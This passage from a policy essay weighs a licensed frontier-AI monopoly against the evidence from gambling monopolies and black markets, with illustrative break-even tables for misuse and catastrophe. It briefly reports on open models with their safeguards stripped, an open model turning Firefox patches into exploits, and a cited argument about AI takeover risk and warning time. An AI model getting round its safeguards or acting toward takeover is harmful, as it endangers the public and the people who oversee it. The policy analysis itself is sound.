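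The exemption that American laboratories have requested for security threats would cover some of this cooperation. An exemption for agreements on release speed would be more dangerous. Releasing models more slowly saves companies money and lets them charge for old models longer, so they might choose a pace that suited their profits and present it as a safety measure.

Voluntary agreements are also fragile. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or race while safety research advances. When neither firm leads, both can hold back as long as their systems are only slightly ahead of what researchers know how to make safe, but beyond that point they race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that checking compliance slows a race during development but can make the final stage, when one side may try to break away, less stable.

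Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator set that limit for every developer the act covers. The regulator would need to detect secret training runs and resist pressure from several companies at once, but it could compare what they report and close one without closing them all.

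## Does the gambling evidence apply to frontier AI?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between gambling monopolies and the proposals for a single AI developer. People who write about AI policy usually compare AI with nuclear power or aviation, and some opponents of a ban compare the ban with drug prohibition. Unlike those cases, gambling provides years of figures on a legal online service whose users can easily reach unlicensed rivals. But some differences between the two markets make an AI monopoly look better than the gambling record suggests, while others make it look worse.

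### Harm to players and harm to strangers

Most gambling harm falls on the player and the player's family. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) describes people who come to depend on others for money, with consequences that can devastate families. The gambling evidence best fits AI harms that also fall mainly on users and their families, such as harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice.

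The harms that led people to propose licensing fall mostly on people other than the user. Martin writes that Artex, one of the hacking tools the NCSC named, was reportedly behind an incident that compromised the European Commission in October 2026. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers avoid products that hurt them, which adds to the pressure from liability law, but they have no such reason to avoid products that hurt outsiders. A company that causes a disaster also may not have enough money to pay for it. Competition between AI companies therefore protects outsiders less than competition between casinos protects players. This is a reason for stricter control, but stricter control doesn't require a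 single developer.

Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, proposes a monopoly in insurance instead of AI development. One specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few major developers against catastrophic losses, which would give it a financial reason to inspect all of them.

Harm to strangers is also harder to count. Researchers measure gambling harm by surveying gamblers, but a survey of AI users would miss a patient whose hospital had to cancel an operation after a cyberattack.

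### The cost of entering the market

An unlicensed casino can rent its games and open a website, so closing one site achieves little when thousands of others remain. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes so many chips that a government could list every organisation able to do it. This makes the case for a monopoly stronger in AI than in gambling, because officials would have few rivals to watch.

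The advantage shrinks for models slightly behind the frontier. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 18 months throughout their history, a longer lag than most recent measurements show, and that their developers have had far smaller budgets. Adapting someone else's model costs even less. Lawfare reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same article argues that after the American order of June 2026, foreign businesses had good reason to look for alternatives to American AI, and that the easiest to find were Chinese or open.

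Järvinen-Tassopoulos and colleagues describe Malta and Gibraltar as hubs that license gambling companies to serve players elsewhere in Europe. A small country with cheap electricity could similarly host AI models for foreign customers without training any itself.

Drug prohibition points to a risk that the gambling evidence can't show. Growers of illegal cannabis had a reason to breed stronger plants, since a smaller package is easier to hide. Limits on chips could likewise reward developers who learn to train good models with less computing power.

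### Whether the unlicensed product is worse

Many players think unlicensed gambling sites are better than licensed ones. Besides the odds and games that Swedish players mentioned, research for the Gambling Commission found that people in Britain wanted lighter identity checks, payment in other currencies and no stake limits.

Open AI models are cheaper, but they trail the best closed ones by three to ten months. Someone who leaves the licensed provider for an open model therefore gets a less capable one, which should keep the diversion share below what gambling would suggest. The lag also gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has a new capability, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. CEPS adds that Anthropic gave early access to its strongest hacking model to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already afford good security. Hospitals and town councils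 benefit much less from the lag.

A model that lags by a few months can still do harm. A report from October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. A month later, the NCSC judged that the tools it had seen gave typical attackers no new ability. Both findings can be true if skilled people could always write such attacks, but seldom so cheaply.

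The lag in quality also matters least to people whom the licensed provider would refuse. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make child abuse images prefer open models. They can run these models offline, where almost nobody can moderate the output. The lack of safeguards attracts them as better odds attract gamblers. The lag would therefore deter ordinary customers more than the people a licence is meant to stop.

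### Products that nobody can recall

A gambling regulator can correct its mistakes. The Dutch regulator could raise its deposit limits next year, and blocking a casino keeps out at least its casual players. A government can withdraw a hosted AI model even faster, as the June order showed. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the government made that decision in one evening on verbal evidence, disabled a system that millions of people relied on, and gave no written reason or way to contest it.

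Nobody can withdraw published weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

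Trial and error, which has worked tolerably well for gambling regulators, is therefore a poor way to decide which weights a developer may publish. This difference supports requiring permission before release more than it supports a monopoly on training.

### Who leaves first

In May 2022, Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of these, 135 had used the national self-exclusion register, and 80 percent of them scored 3 or more on the problem gambling index, compared with 21 percent of the other gamblers. Forty-nine percent of the self-excluders had gambled anyway, and 89 percent of that group scored 3 or more, compared with 69 percent of those who had kept to their exclusion.

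Not all of that gambling was on foreign sites, because the Swedish register doesn't cover lottery tickets bought in a shop. About 8 percent of people on Gamstop, Britain's self-exclusion register, have bet with unlicensed companies, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). That is much lower than 49 percent, but it counts only unlicensed betting. Many of these sites call themselves "non-Gamstop casinos", so they advertise directly to people who have tried to stop.

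Two other sources fit the same pattern. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that Swedish patients who gambled despite excluding themselves mostly used unregistered sites, and more often had other psychiatric conditions than patients who stayed away. London Loves Business' *UK gambling policy shortcomings have opened the door to black market activity* reports a survey by the British organisation Deal Me Out, in which 67 percent of those who had played on black-market sites had excluded themselves through Gamstop. That figure is weak evidence, because an organisation that works on gambling harm probably reaches many people harmed by gambling.

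People who share AI models without safeguards often label them "uncensored", which attracts users whom ChatGPT or Claude has refused. Many of the riskiest users, like the attackers the NCSC described, have therefore already left mainstream services.

Most people a monopoly pushed out would leave for other reasons. A small company, for example, might not be able to afford the licensee's prices. The Gambling Commission found that, apart from self-excluders, people mostly use illegal sites alongside legal ones. A company could likewise pay the licensee for its hardest tasks and use an open model for the rest. This would considerably lower the licensee's share of use but hardly change the amount of harm.

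A diversion share that counts customers would therefore be even more misleading for AI than it is for gambling. The harm would be negligible if 30 percent of customers left and all of them wrote marketing copy, but it could be serious if 2 percent left because the licensee had refused to help them break into computers.

### Break-even figures for everyday misuse

The break-even condition can account for this if we measure misuse instead of customers. Suppose that fraud, hacking and similar misuse of legal AI services cause 100 units of harm a year. The government closes every provider but one and requires the remaining one to check its users strictly, which pushes 40 of the 100 units off the legal service. A share d of those 40 moves to unlicensed models, where the same people do r times as much harm as before, and the rest stops. The other 60 units remain on the licensed service because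 its checks miss them.

Every number here is illustrative, since nobody has measured d or r for AI.

| Total misuse harm, starting from 100 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 64 | 72 | 92 |
| d = 0.5 | 70 | 90 | 140 |
| d = 0.9 | 78 | 114 | 204 |

The left-hand column has no real counterpart in gambling. A player is unlikely to be safer at an unlicensed casino than at a licensed one, but an unlicensed AI model may be less useful to a criminal than a licensed one. If a crime requires the best available model, pushing criminals onto a weaker one reduces harm even if every criminal switches. If the crime requires only a moderately good model that never refuses, r is above 1.

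The value of d probably varies as much as r. Someone who idly asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter may give up after a refusal, while the attackers the NCSC described had already found other models. The gambling evidence on committed users, from the Swedish self-excluders and SINTEF's interviews in Norway, points to the middle row. Determined AI users can switch more easily than those gamblers could, so their d may be nearer the bottom row, where the policy breaks even when r is only about 1.1.

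The table leaves out any growth in misuse by people who already use unlicensed models. If that misuse now causes another 100 units of harm, a 10% increase would cancel the gain in the middle cell.

A government could require the same strict checks from five companies as from one. A sole licensee could ban someone from all legal AI, but several companies could do much the same by sharing a list of banned customers, if privacy law allowed it.

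### Break-even figures for catastrophe

Gambling harm comes from millions of bets, so a government that moves 90 percent of play onto legal sites has dealt with most of the harm it can address. An AI catastrophe could come from a single system, including one that has never had a customer, so the danger could stay the same even if 99 percent of AI use were licensed.

This kind of risk depends more on the number of developers and the care each one takes than on the share of users. If each developer independently has some chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is one minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. For five developers with a 1 percent risk each, that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

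Suppose a monopoly replaces the five developers with one licensee, and one unlicensed developer continues illegally. The licensee's risk might be as high as 2 percent, perhaps because it has more chips than any of the five had and no peers to find its mistakes. Under the race models, its risk would be lower. The 2 percent figure is also illustrative.

| Developers | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if they all fail together |
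|---|---|---|
| Five licensed at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| One licensee at 2%, one unlicensed at 2% | 4.0% | 2% |
| One licensee at 2%, one unlicensed at 4% | 5.9% | 4% |
| Five licensed at 1%, one unlicensed at 2% | 6.8% | 2% |

In the middle column, the monopoly is safer than five licensed developers if the unlicensed developer has a 2 percent risk of disaster, and more dangerous if that risk is 4 percent. The two regimes are equally safe at about 3 percent, because the chance that the monopolist and the unlicensed developer both avoid disaster is then 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.951, the same as the chance that all five licensed developers do.

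That comparison is unfair to the monopoly because it treats the unlicensed developer as something the monopoly created. Chinese laboratories will build advanced models whatever the United States does about its own companies. The last row adds one such developer, with a risk of 2 percent, to the five licensed ones, for a total risk of 6.8 percent. An American monopoly would have a lower total risk than that unless it raised the foreign developer's risk from 2 percent to more than 4.9 percent.

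A licensed monopoly might somewhat raise the risk from foreign competitors. Davidson and Hadshar feared that a national project would make China speed up its AI development. Closing four frontier companies would also put thousands of researchers out of work. Up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, according to Lawfare, and some would probably go home and work for a competitor. Norway had no similar reason to worry about what technicians would go on to build when it expelled its private slot machine companies.

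In the last column, all developers use the same flawed method, which is the opposite extreme from independence. A safer company then has a disaster only when the riskier ones do too, so the total risk equals that of the riskiest developer. Under this assumption, five careful companies have a lower total risk than a careless licensee with an unlicensed competitor. The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where.

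The unlicensed developer's risk also depends on how far behind it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models pose only a limited threat of an AI takeover because the closed frontier is about six months ahead. If the leading systems are under control, they would have that long to warn people and prepare. This is a reasonable argument for a small number in the unlicensed developer's row. But the main attraction of a monopoly is that the licensee could slow down, and each month of delay would use up a month of warning, so a three-month pause would halve the warning time.

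### What a regulator could borrow from gambling

The evidence on enforcement applies best to AI. Finland reserved online gambling for one company, did little to hinder the others and lost about half of the money to them, while Norway hindered them and lost less. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that generally favours markets, argues that crackdowns alone haven't ended offshore gambling because demand persists, technical workarounds exist and the authorities lack jurisdiction abroad. All three obstacles apply to AI models hosted in another country. ICLE recommends offering gamblers legal sites they want to use. An AI licensee that charged too much or refused too many harmless requests would lose customers, as an unattractive gambling monopoly does.

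Winning users back can increase harm. The evidence for this is clearer for alcohol than for gambling, because deaths are easier to count than gambling problems. In 2004 Finland cut its alcohol taxes by about a third, largely because Estonia was joining the European Union and Finns could soon bring home cheap alcohol almost without limit. Drinking rose by about a tenth that year, and alcohol-related deaths rose too. An AI licensee that relaxed its safeguards to compete with open models could keep its customers but increase the total harm.

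A high channelisation rate would be as poor a measure of harm for AI as it is for gambling. Someone would have to test whether the licensed model was harder to misuse than the open ones, and repeat the test as the models changed.

The gambling percentages don't carry over to frontier AI. The unlicensed share in Finland or the Netherlands reflects a product that players often prefer to the legal one and that is sold to people who mostly harm themselves. The meaning of leakage also changes. According to SoloAzar, a gambling news site, the British regulator found that some activity on illegal sites takes no business from legal companies, because some of those players can't gamble legally. Much open-weight use also takes no business from closed AI companies, because a researcher who needs to modify a model, or a clinic that can't send patients' data abroad, would never have been their customer.

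Regulators should also ask who produced a figure. The gambling researchers Newall and Jonsson (2026) make this case about their industry's claims in *Gambling industry black market warnings about illegal gambling need to be critically evaluated*. AI companies have similar interests. A licensed company gains if officials believe that strict rules will drive its customers to Chinese models, but it also gains if officials restrict those models.

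Anthropic's position on open models, published in July 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate a company's commercial interests from its policy arguments. The company supports open models where the risks are limited, but wants tighter chip export controls, action against large-scale copying of models and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

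An AI regulator could check such claims more easily than a gambling regulator can. Companies that host open models bill by the token, and OpenRouter already publishes weekly totals for each model. Sweden's gambling regulator has to guess what a visit to an unlicensed casino is worth. A government could require domestic hosts to report their totals before it restricted anything, and it would then have the baseline that most gambling reforms lacked. The totals would still leave out models people run on their own machines.
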